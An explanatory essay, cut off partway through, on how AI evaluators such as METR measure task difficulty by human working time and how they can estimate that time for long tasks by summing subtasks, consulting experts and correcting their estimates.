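# Estimating how hard a task is when no person can be timed doing it

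## How human working time measures difficulty, and where timing people stops

People who test AI models often measure a task's difficulty by human working time, which is the time a skilled person needs to finish the task. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Rewriting a trading simulator so that it runs up to thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes about eight hours. Testers then rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate.

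Measuring a task's difficulty by human working time requires timing someone who completes it. This is usually too expensive for evaluators when the work takes weeks or months, and it is impossible when nobody has solved the problem. Such tasks now matter a great deal, because the strongest models already finish most of the work for which human times exist. Evaluators therefore use substitutes for the missing times, and the reliability of a claim such as "this model can do a month of work" depends on how accurate the substitute is.

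### Why evaluators chose time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The researchers objected that models outgrow each benchmark faster than the last, and that a score of 60% on one cannot be compared with 60% on another. Benchmarks therefore provided no common scale for comparing GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025.

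Test makers have often ranked questions by how few people can answer them, rather than by how long they take. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained the choice of time in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025: models could already solve Olympiad mathematics that hardly anyone can solve, yet they often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted a measure that leaves out expertise and comes closer to the number of actions a task requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people who can multiply 67 by 34 on paper need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, though the second skill is much rarer. Rein took the objection seriously and called the subject speculative. Human time therefore measures how much work a task takes a competent person, but not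 how hard it is to become competent. That omission probably matters little for an ordinary software project, but it could matter a lot for a research problem whose difficulty lies in one rare idea.

The case for using human working time to measure difficulty is mostly empirical. Across METR's first set of tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that human time barely tracks difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty for a model rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

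In a list of the method's limits that METR (2026) published, Thomas Kwa noted that the tasks models can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to operate a computer by sight than when they write software. Kwa also noted that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with a model's success rate. Kwa did not know why, since price should rise with the hours a job takes.

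### From human times to a time horizon

METR runs each model on each task several times and marks every run as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are parameters fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, whatever the value of β. So h is the model's 50% time horizon, the human time for tasks it should complete half the time. The exponent β sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

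For a different success rate p, solve the same equation for t. The horizon at rate p is

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which means that each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. This makes β in the formula above about 0.87. At 80%, the term 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.87 is about 0.2, so a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. That agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

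The curve extends beyond the evidence in both directions. It gives the same model an 8% chance of succeeding at a 167-hour task, a month of work, and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. Kwa thought that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though readers often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work on its own. The AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always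 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's method is related to item response theory, a family of models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. METR instead fixes the difficulties beforehand, from human times, and estimates only the ability. Nguyen and Fithian regard this tie to an outside scale as the method's key idea, since it turns an abstract ability score into hours. It also means that errors in the human times directly affect the result. The formula contains t and h only as a ratio, so doubling every human time would double every horizon.

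METR's published error margins do not account for that problem. They reflect how much the horizon would change with a different sample of tasks and runs, and they are already wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12.

### How METR times people

Where possible, t comes from a human baseline, which is the measured time and success rate of skilled people attempting the same task as the AI. METR pays people, called baseliners, to make these attempts. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top hundred universities. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating, and it pays bonuses for succeeding and for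 finishing faster than other baseliners.

METR then combines the successful attempts with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n working times together and takes the nth root. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. A few people take far longer than the rest, and the geometric mean keeps their times from dominating the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts the performance of models better. Kwa later estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

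Most of the tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and follow the method just described. Two smaller collections use different methods. SWAA consists of single steps that take seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password, and METR's own staff did the timing. RE-Bench consists of research engineering problems with no natural end point, such as making a training script run as fast as possible, so METR fixed the time at eight hours and measured the quality of the work. A model passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

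For the first suite, of about 170 tasks, METR collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead has little to do with the task's difficulty, and may partly explain why human time predicts so little in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found the curve flat.

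### What an anchor has to state

A difficulty anchor is whatever fixes a task's place on the scale. It can be a human baseline, an estimate, or an old project. Any anchor in hours represents the working time of a person, called the reference worker, and the number means little until the evaluator has described that person.

Familiarity with a project makes the largest recorded difference to working time. Kwa and colleagues compared how long METR's own staff and outside contractors took to solve real problems from a code repository the staff maintained. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The comparison covers only four jobs, so the range is rough. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer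 five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the models failed at it in about thirty attempts. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project.

Working time also depends on skill, separately from context. METR's contractors are good, but Kwa expects that top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would beat their times. A task that such an engineer estimates at one week would therefore be harder than one with a contractor baseline of one week.

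Working time also depends on the tools people use, which now include AI. METR discarded HCAST attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools, but RE-Bench allowed them. In a METR pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a training script. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. An anchor that allows "AI tools" without naming them could therefore mean either time.

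Person-hours count the active work of everyone involved, while calendar time also includes nights, weekends and waiting. Kwa and colleagues treat a month as 167 working hours, whereas a calendar month has about 730. A team's person-hours can also exceed the calendar hours. Five people working full time for three weeks put in 600 person-hours over 504 calendar hours, though nobody worked for more than 120. Whether 600 or 120 hours describes the difficulty depends on whether the work can be divided. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

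Last, an anchor has to come with an account of how failed attempts were handled. A failed attempt is censored, meaning it shows only that the task needs more time than the person spent. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in 6 hours, and the other two stop at 8 hours without finishing. METR's rule gives a length of 6 hours, although the median person would have needed more than 8. Failures are common, since only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench combined succeeded.

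METR left failures out because many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, an interruption or a gap in their own expertise. The pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up when other tasks promised better earnings. But Kwa and colleagues accept that excluding failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to account for failures, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

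### Where timing ends

Few of the longest tasks in TH1.1, METR's task suite of January 2026, have measured human times. The suite has 228 tasks: 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. METR puts 31 of them at eight hours or more, and no task is longer than 30 hours. METR has human baselines for only 5 of those 31, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of all tasks in the suite have estimated rather than measured times, so the estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks.

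A statistical review by METR compared estimates with human baselines on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single human attempt, so timing one person is only slightly more accurate than estimating. However, the comparison could use only tasks that some baseliner had finished, which leaves out many of the tasks that have only an estimate.

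The estimated lengths of long tasks are also likely to contain errors in both directions. Tasks at the top of any noisy list tend to be there partly because their lengths were overestimated, and according to the review, most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than stated. Dropping failed attempts, however, lowers the estimates. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The review's attempt to correct for noise lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, with anything from no change to a 60% cut still possible.

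In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, TH1.1. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and near the top of TH1.1 the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose contents are public, the figure dropped to just over 7 hours, and most of the difference came from RE-Bench, which has five tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November on a set with longer tasks, known as TH2. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes these too as "estimated"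 to take people far longer.

Money is the most obvious reason for the ceiling. Kwa called both building tasks and timing people "super expensive", and said that the team did only as much of each as a sound result required. A month-long task would add a single point to the curve, and four attempts at 167 hours each would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of all the human time behind METR's first suite. At $143.61 an hour, Kwa and colleagues' figure for a mid-level Google engineer, those attempts would cost about $96,000. If half of the people fail, four successes would cost twice that.

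People also stop before they finish a task. An outside author of an HCAST task complained in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that baseliners could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that most of them effectively had an eight-hour limit. When Kwa and colleagues computed a time horizon for their baseliners as they would for an AI model, they got an hour and a half, although people paid for up to eight hours of work ought to have a horizon of about eight hours. They attribute the gap more to the pay scheme than to the people, which seems fair, but a better scheme would have to keep someone interested for weeks in an artificial assignment whose result nobody needs.

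For some tasks, qualified people are hard to find at any fee METR would normally pay. One task Rein described uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints. The solver must find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same fingerprint, and this requires knowing the published attacks and being able to adapt them. Rein believed that METR had no baseline for this task and had estimated the time instead.

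AI assistance has recently made it harder to time people. Programmers now routinely work with AI, so someone who has to do without it for a month is no longer working normally. If the evaluator allows AI, the recorded time depends on the assistant. Each better model then shortens the recorded times for the tasks meant to measure it, and once a model can do a task alone, the human time falls to the few minutes it takes to ask.

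A month of work is hard to put in a test, even with unlimited funds. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects of that length involve colleagues, managers and changes of plan. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets a manager's feedback for three years or one who works entirely alone, and pointed out that nothing in the suite could settle it. Large projects are also harder to grade, because a program can seldom check whether they succeeded.

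### Three kinds of missing time

It helps to separate the situations in which an evaluator has no measured time, because the remedies differ.

Some tasks are hard to time only because timing them is expensive. Thousands of engineers could each build a given piece of business software in three months, and an evaluator with enough money could hire ten of them. Such a task has a human completion time in the ordinary sense, and many people have done similar projects. An evaluator can pay for timed attempts at a few of these tasks to check the estimates for the rest.

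For other tasks, the few people qualified to do the work have other jobs and aren't available. They may still be able to judge how hard a task is, since an expert who won't spend a month doing it may spend an hour thinking about it. But timing contractors wouldn't be a good check on that judgement, because a contractor's failure would reflect their own ability more than the task's difficulty.

The third situation is a task that no one has ever done, such as proving an open conjecture. Kwa and colleagues made sure that every task in their suite was possible by having a person complete it at least once, which cannot be done for an unsolved problem. Its human time is the time somebody would hypothetically need, and it may have no finite value if the conjecture is false or the method does not exist.

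When evaluators can't time a person on a task, they have four main ways to estimate its difficulty. They can break the task into parts short enough to time or estimate, and add up the parts. They can ask experts or language models how long the whole task would take. They can look up how long comparable projects took, using timesheets, version histories and similar records. Or they can build a model-relative scale, which ranks tasks by which AI models solve them instead of by human time. That scale can be converted to hours only by using tasks that also have a human time.

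## Adding up an estimate from subtasks

An evaluator who can't pay someone to work for a month can often pay several people to work for a day. The evaluator can split the long task into pieces, time people on some of them, estimate how long the others would take, and add up the results.

### How to build the sum

Each piece needs a starting point and an end that somebody can check, so that a person who has never seen the rest of the project could do it. Pieces of up to about eight hours are practical, since that was the effective limit for most of METR's baseliners. Whoever splits the task should preferably not have seen a solution, because a list based on a finished solution leaves out the wrong turns, which may have taken much of the time.

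The evaluator then pays people to do a sample of the pieces. If the project has ten pieces averaging 11 hours each, four attempts at each of three pieces would take about 130 hours, while four attempts at the whole project would take well over 400. People estimate the times for the other seven pieces, ideally knowing how long the first three took.

The last part of the estimate covers work that belongs to no single piece: planning the split, passing information from one piece to the next, and making the finished parts work together. In *Estimating Software Costs*, a handbook for project managers, Jones explains that estimators forget this work because they usually go through a project phase by phase, and integration, quality assurance and technical writing are not phases. Together these three can take more than 25% of the total effort, and Jones blames their omission for the optimism of most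 manual estimates.

The sum also depends on the choice of reference worker. If ten newcomers do one subtask each, all ten have to learn the project, while one person doing the whole job learns it once. This repeated learning could make the sum much too high, since METR's contractors were much slower than maintainers who already knew the code. Very small subtasks add to the error because reading the instructions takes up a large share of the time spent on each one.

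### A worked example

Suppose a project consists of ten subtasks, each with a median time of 8 hours. The times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their natural logarithms follow the usual bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two thirds of attempts at a subtask then take between 3.6 and 18 hours, and one in twenty takes 30 hours or more.

The medians sum to 80 hours, but that is too low for the expected total. Nobody can save more than 8 hours on an 8-hour piece, while an unlucky person can lose 20, so the average lies above the median. For a log-normal distribution with spread σ,

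average = median × e^(σ²/2)

With σ at 0.8, this gives 8 × e^0.32, or about 11 hours for each piece and 110 for all ten. Adding 25% for integration brings the estimate to about 138 hours. Jones's 25% is a share of the whole project, including integration, so applying it that way means dividing 110 by 0.75, which gives about 147 hours. If the ten times vary independently, the project has about a one in six chance of taking 80 hours or less, even before integration.

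Averages are the only figures that an evaluator can safely add. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, found that professionals with experience in estimation often add other figures as if they were averages, and that this produces both overestimates and underestimates. The size of the mistake in this example depends on what the estimator gives for each piece:

| Figure given for each piece | Hours per piece | Sum of ten | Correct figure for all ten together |
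|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely time | 4.2 | 42 | about 95 |
| Median | 8 | 80 | about 105 |
| Average | 11 | 110 | 110 |
| Time that 90% of attempts stay under | 22 | 223 | about 150 |

An expert who gives the most likely time for each of ten subtasks and adds them up would therefore put the project at less than half its expected length.

The most uncertain piece affects the expected total most. If one of the ten has a spread of 2 instead of 0.8, its median is still 8 hours, but its average is 59 and the expected total rises from 110 to 158. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, concluded that planners should look for the tasks with the highest uncertainty, because those dominate the total. For projects of more than a few weeks, he had found that adding up subprojects worked far worse than a gut feeling based on how nervous the unexpected risks made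 him. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that an evaluator should spend money on timing people on the pieces nobody is sure about, rather than on three chosen at random.

The correct figures in the table's last column assume that the pieces vary independently, so that a slow piece and a fast one partly cancel. Under that assumption, the standard deviation of the total is 33 hours, and the middle 80% of outcomes run from roughly 75 to 150 hours. With n pieces that each have standard deviation s, and a correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

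s√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

In this example, each of the ten pieces has a standard deviation of 10.4 hours. If the pieces vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 33 hours. A correlation of 0.3 between pieces nearly doubles that, to 63 hours. If all ten pieces always overrun together, it reaches 104 hours, and the middle 80% of outcomes run from 29 to 223 hours. The average total is 110 hours in all three cases.

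Errors in the subtask estimates are almost certainly somewhat correlated. A slow worker will be slow on every piece, and a misunderstanding about the project will affect many of them. The way people make estimates adds more correlation. Jørgensen (2004), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, filmed teams of professionals at work. In one discussion, a project leader first guessed 40 hours for a set of eight user screens, then multiplied 14 hours by eight to get 112, and settled with a colleague on 100. Multiplying this way also multiplies any error in the 14 hours by eight. Other teams set design, testing and administration as fixed proportions of the programming time, so any error in the programming estimate carried over to those estimates too.

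Correlation also affects where the project belongs on METR's scale. METR uses the geometric mean of people's times, which equals the median for a log-normal distribution. By this measure, the ten pieces together take about 105 hours if their times vary independently. If they always overrun together, the 
total is 80 hours, because it is then just ten times the figure for a single piece.

### Whether the pieces make up the whole

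Adding up subtask estimates assumes that a project is the sum of its pieces. METR's rule that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task gives a reason to doubt this. METR applies the same rule to searching ten million words for a few hidden facts. The hours of such work do add up, but the total doesn't measure how difficult the work is.

Most long projects may partly divide into subtasks. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Someone debugging one failing test for an hour can't hand the next line of code to a colleague, because the right next step depends on everything that came before. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting one another, so one person will probably finish it fastest. A month's work benefits from a design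 document and a list of separate jobs that several people can do at once. People nearly always divide projects that take years of labour. Cotra therefore suggests that many large software projects might be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. Her possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year.

If that were the full story, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some copies would divide up the work, others would do it, and good records would make it unnecessary for anyone to understand the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because teams benefit a lot from members who understand the larger purpose in ways that a list of jobs can't capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this understanding to carry it out might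 take two months alone.

Her guess suggests that adding up subtasks can underestimate a project. An evaluator who hands out ten well-specified pieces has already divided the work, and the sum omits the time that took unless somebody adds it back. Two months on a six-month project is a larger share than the 25% in the worked example, which was meant to cover integration as well. The omission matters even more if the model under test will have to do its own planning. The sum is also most accurate for projects that divide cleanly, for which total hours are the poorest measure of difficulty.

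Cotra reports that her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need alone. This would deal with the bundle problem directly. In the worked example, the work before integration would take one person about 110 hours. Ten people who could all start at once would finish when the slowest of them did, typically after about 27 hours. If each piece depended on the one before, the team would save no time. The ratio of the one-person time to the team time therefore shows how far the project is a bundle of independent pieces.

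According to Cotra, team time and solo time have been very similar so far in METR's suite, where tasks range from a second to perhaps 20 hours. The two could soon differ. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, each further doubling of solo time adds less real difficulty than the last, and horizons measured in solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially. But team time is even harder to observe than solo time, because nobody will hire a large team just to get a baseline. It also depends on the team's size and how well its members already work together, so anyone using team time as an anchor would have to state both.

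*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the 50% time horizon of the best public models between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A commenter replied that such tasks might be much shorter by a related measure: the smallest number of hours T such that an unlimited supply of people could finish the project if each worked on it for only T hours. For instance, someone rebuilding an existing program can pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, fix that one thing and leave. The commenter thought the horizon might be only a few days or a week by this measure.

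The post's author found that reasonably likely, but wanted to cap total labour at about 100 times what the task would normally require, because the definition breaks down with unlimited labour. The author also warned that it is harder to tell what horizons on this scale mean in practice. A model with a one-week horizon under the new definition could greatly speed up AI research, while a one-week horizon in the original sense would matter much less.

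T and team time can differ. If a project consists of a hundred simple steps that must be done in strict order, a team takes as long as one person, but each worker needs to stay for only one step. T measures how much one person has to learn and remember, which is probably closer to what limits a model that loses track of long projects. An evaluator can get some idea of T without much work by having one person do two neighbouring pieces while two strangers do one each, with only written notes between them. If the strangers take about as long in total and their parts fit together, the project is close to a bundle where those pieces meet. If their parts don't fit, the sum needs a larger allowance for integration.

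### Whether splitting makes estimates more accurate

Someone who timed every subtask would only have to guess how long it takes to combine them. In practice, people estimate most subtasks instead of timing them, so it matters whether splitting up a task makes their estimates more accurate. Psychologists have studied two ways of doing this. In "unpacking", people think about the parts and then estimate the whole. In summing, they estimate each part and add up the answers.

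Unpacking a task into its parts usually raises estimates, which helps where people would otherwise guess too low. In a well-known experiment by Kruger and Evans, people predicted that their Christmas shopping would take more days if they first listed everyone they had to buy for. But Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014) showed in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* that the effect depends on which parts people think of. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. The average answer was 8.5 minutes, but it was 6.2 minutes when the question mentioned adding italics and bold type, and 12.7 when it mentioned inserting special phonetic characters.

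In a second experiment, 101 students estimated how long it would take to get ready for a date. Mentioning a step at the very start, taking off jogging clothes, led to longer estimates (74 minutes) than mentioning one at the very end, putting on the chosen outfit (49 minutes). In a third group of 125, mentioning things that people think of anyway, such as taking a shower, made no significant difference. Nobody did these tasks, so the experiments can't show which estimates were accurate. They do show that a partial list is risky, because a checklist that happens to name the quick parts of a project could make an expert's estimate shorter than it would be with no checklist.

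Summing has a more regular effect, because people tend to overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones. Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, counted the errors in 35 comparisons from earlier research. For tasks under an hour, 10 of 18 estimates were too low, close to an even split. For tasks of one to 55 days, 11 of 13 were too low. Replacing a single estimate for a long task with estimates for many short subtasks should therefore raise the total.

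Estimating subtasks separately tends to lengthen the total, which helps only if the estimate would otherwise have been too short. Forsyth and Burt had 40 students schedule and then carry out six office jobs, such as proofreading three pages and delivering eight letters. Each student estimated three of the jobs separately and the other three as a set. Most estimates were too long, and estimating jobs as a set made them more accurate. The researchers attributed this to rounding. People allow five or ten minutes for a seven-minute job, and more often choose ten, so every extra estimate is another chance to add time. An expert who rounds every six-hour piece up to an eight-hour day would add 20 hours to a ten-piece project.

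People's estimates for the parts of a task don't add up to their estimate for the whole, even when they give one after the other. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then asked how long each part and the whole session had taken. The estimates for the parts added up to more than the parts' true length, but the median estimate for the whole session was 10.9 minutes, when it had lasted 12.1. The error in people's first answer also carried over into later ones, so splitting a task into parts might raise estimates simply because people start with a short part and overestimate it. The participants were remembering a few minutes rather than predicting weeks, so the result is only weak evidence about long projects.

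Jørgensen's study comes much closer to what an evaluator needs. He recruited seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers, from the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy. Every team estimated the hours needed for two real projects from their written specifications, one by adding up activities and the other as a whole. The company knew that the projects had taken 1,340 and 766 hours, or about eight and five months of one person's work.

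| Project | Average error, adding up activities | Average error, estimating the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1,340 hours | 23% | 45% |
| 766 hours | 31% | 55% |

Two of the seven whole-project estimates came from teams that remembered similar projects and how long those had taken. Both were within 12% of the truth, better than the average for adding up activities. The other five were off by 67% on average. Jørgensen therefore advised companies to estimate from the bottom up unless they have very similar projects for comparison. In the transcripts, teams that added up activities spent 49% of their discussion working out what the project involved, compared with 31% for the others, which may explain why adding up activities helped.

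An average error of 23 to 31% is small compared with the factor of four that METR found for its own estimates, but the study's conditions favored the method. The company had done many similar projects, the specifications were nearly complete, and the developers were used to adding up activities. Seven teams are too few to settle the matter, and Jørgensen cites an earlier study in which adding up made professionals more over-optimistic. A first impression can also distort the total. One team's gut feeling for the 766-hour project was more than 2,000 hours. Its two members then added up the activities to 1,168 hours and still believed this was too low.

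Splitting a task into parts, by any method tried so far, has not cured estimators' overconfidence. Jørgensen's teams were on average 86% confident that the true figure lay between their minimum and maximum, but it did so only 43% of the time, whichever method they used. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) had advanced programming students estimate their own working times for whole projects and for their parts. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' ranges. Neither splitting the projects nor training in estimation helped, but a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits did. An evaluator should therefore base the spread in the calculation on measured times, such as several people's attempts at the same piece, rather than on estimators' ranges.

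### From success on the pieces to success on the whole

A model's chance of completing a project can also be estimated by testing it on the pieces, but multiplying its success rates assumes that every failure is independent and final. Under that assumption, a model that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of completing all ten. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed 93% of the time on each step, or 99.3% if there were a hundred steps.

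METR's curve gives higher odds. With the average slope given earlier, a model that succeeds at 90% of 8-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and a 55% chance of completing an 80-hour task. The gap may exist because failures cluster. Cotra notes that METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated times above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten some of the time, and the other five never. If the steps a model fails tend to occur in the same projects, more of the remaining projects contain no such step. In the extreme case, where the model can do either all of a project's steps or none of them, a 90% success rate on steps means a 90% success rate on projects.

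Recovery from errors changes the result even more. Suppose the model detects 80% of its failures and gets one more try at each, again with a 90% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 97.2%, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35% to 75%. If it detected every failure and could keep trying, it would eventually finish any project whose steps were all within its ability. But retrying doesn't help with a step that the model always fails, or with a mistake that looks like a success.

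The Redwood Research post describes the same process in real software work. A model can write a set of tests and then keep correcting its program until the tests pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. The author estimated that 50% horizons were about 20 times longer on tasks that allow this than on METR's suite, up from an earlier estimate of about four times. The advantage shrinks where a program is hard to build through small corrections, as with software that runs on many machines at once, or where progress depends on judgement that no test captures. An evaluator who multiplies success rates therefore needs to state whether the model could check its work and try again. Tests of separate pieces usually can't show whether a model would recover from its own earlier mistakes, as it would have to in a real project, because each piece starts from a correct version of the one before.

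Some evaluators avoid the multiplication by giving the model the whole chain and counting the steps it completes. The UK government's AI Security Institute does this with its multi-step cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model attempts an attack from beginning to end. Counting steps can distinguish between models that never finish, which pass-or-fail scoring can't do. But the count is different from a success rate. A model with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, and no way to recover from a failure, would complete 5.9 steps on average but finish the chain only 35% of the time.

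The share of the steps a model completes can differ from the share of the hours those steps take a person. If the first eight steps take a person an hour each and the last two take 20 hours each, a model that stops after step eight has completed 80% of the steps but only 17% of the hours. Converting a step count into human time therefore requires a time for every step. The later steps are usually the ones with no measured time, because a person has to finish all the earlier ones first. The evaluator can time the later steps by starting some people partway through, with the earlier steps already done, as long as they are also given whatever they would have learned from those steps.

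## Asking experts or language models how long a task would take

Timing a few subtasks still leaves most of a long project to estimate, and some projects don't split into pieces that someone new to them could do in a day. An expert or a language model then has to estimate how long the work would take. An expert needs perhaps an hour for this, and a language model takes almost no time. But both make systematic errors, which an evaluator has to measure before relying on their estimates.

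### Collecting the estimates

The best estimators have done similar work themselves. Across the professions researchers have studied, time predictions are off by 20 to 30% on average, and the large errors come mainly from people with little experience of that kind of work.

Estimators need the full description of the reference worker, or they may simply picture themselves, and a clear statement of what counts as finished.

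They also need to know what kind of figure to give. A developer who says "40 hours" may mean the time if nothing goes wrong, the most likely time, the time they have an even chance of beating, or a safe upper limit. Asking for the times that one in ten, half, and nine in ten such workers would beat is clearer. The middle value should be compared with METR's measured times, which are close to medians. Because people's ranges are usually too narrow, the outer values mainly help to uncover disagreements, for instance when one expert suspects that the data will need weeks of cleaning.

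It also helps to ask how likely the worker is to finish. When METR estimated task lengths for OSWorld, a set of tasks done by operating a computer by sight, it divided people's times by 0.72 because they completed only about 72% of the tasks. The result is the total time it would take, on average, until somebody succeeds, if new people keep trying and each spends about as long. By this rule, a task with a one-in-four chance of success per 100-hour attempt counts as a 400-hour task.

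Dividing a task's time by the chance of success can matter more than the time estimate itself. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which puts the shortest at about 5 minutes and the longest at about 24. METR also estimated that a strong contestant has only a 10% chance of solving the last question, and dividing 24 minutes by 0.1 gives four hours. For its main suite, METR ignores failed attempts, so an evaluator has to apply the same rule to every task on a scale.

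Estimators should write down all their figures before hearing anyone else's.

### Correcting each estimator

The evaluator should mix in several tasks with measured times, without saying which they are. Suppose an expert's estimates for four such tasks turn out as follows:

| Expert's estimate | Measured time | Measured ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 1.5 |
| 4 hours | 10 hours | 2.5 |
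| 6 hours | 6 hours | 1.0 |
| 10 hours | 24 hours | 2.4 |

The expert's correction factor is the geometric mean of the ratios:

(1.5 × 2.5 × 1.0 × 2.4)^(1/4) ≈ 1.73

If the same expert estimates that a new project will take 100 hours, the corrected estimate is 173 hours. With only four ratios to work from, the middle 80% of plausible times runs from about 80 to 380 hours. That range assumes the expert's errors on a 100-hour project resemble those on tasks of a few hours.

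They may not, because people tend to overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones. The evaluator can allow for this by fitting a line:

log(measured) = a + b × log(estimated)

If b is above 1, longer estimates need a larger correction. In this example b is about 1.13, and the line gives about 255 hours for the 100-hour project instead of 173. Four short tasks can't show which figure is better, so the known tasks should be as long as the evaluator can find, even if there are fewer of them.

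### How close estimates come to measured times

Most of METR's estimates fell within a factor of four of the measured time, but estimates of longer work may be less accurate. In METR's first suite, 21 HCAST tasks had no successful baseline, so Kwa and colleagues based their estimates on informal trial runs and on the measured times of similar tasks. Someone estimating a month-long project usually has no trial runs or measured times to work from.

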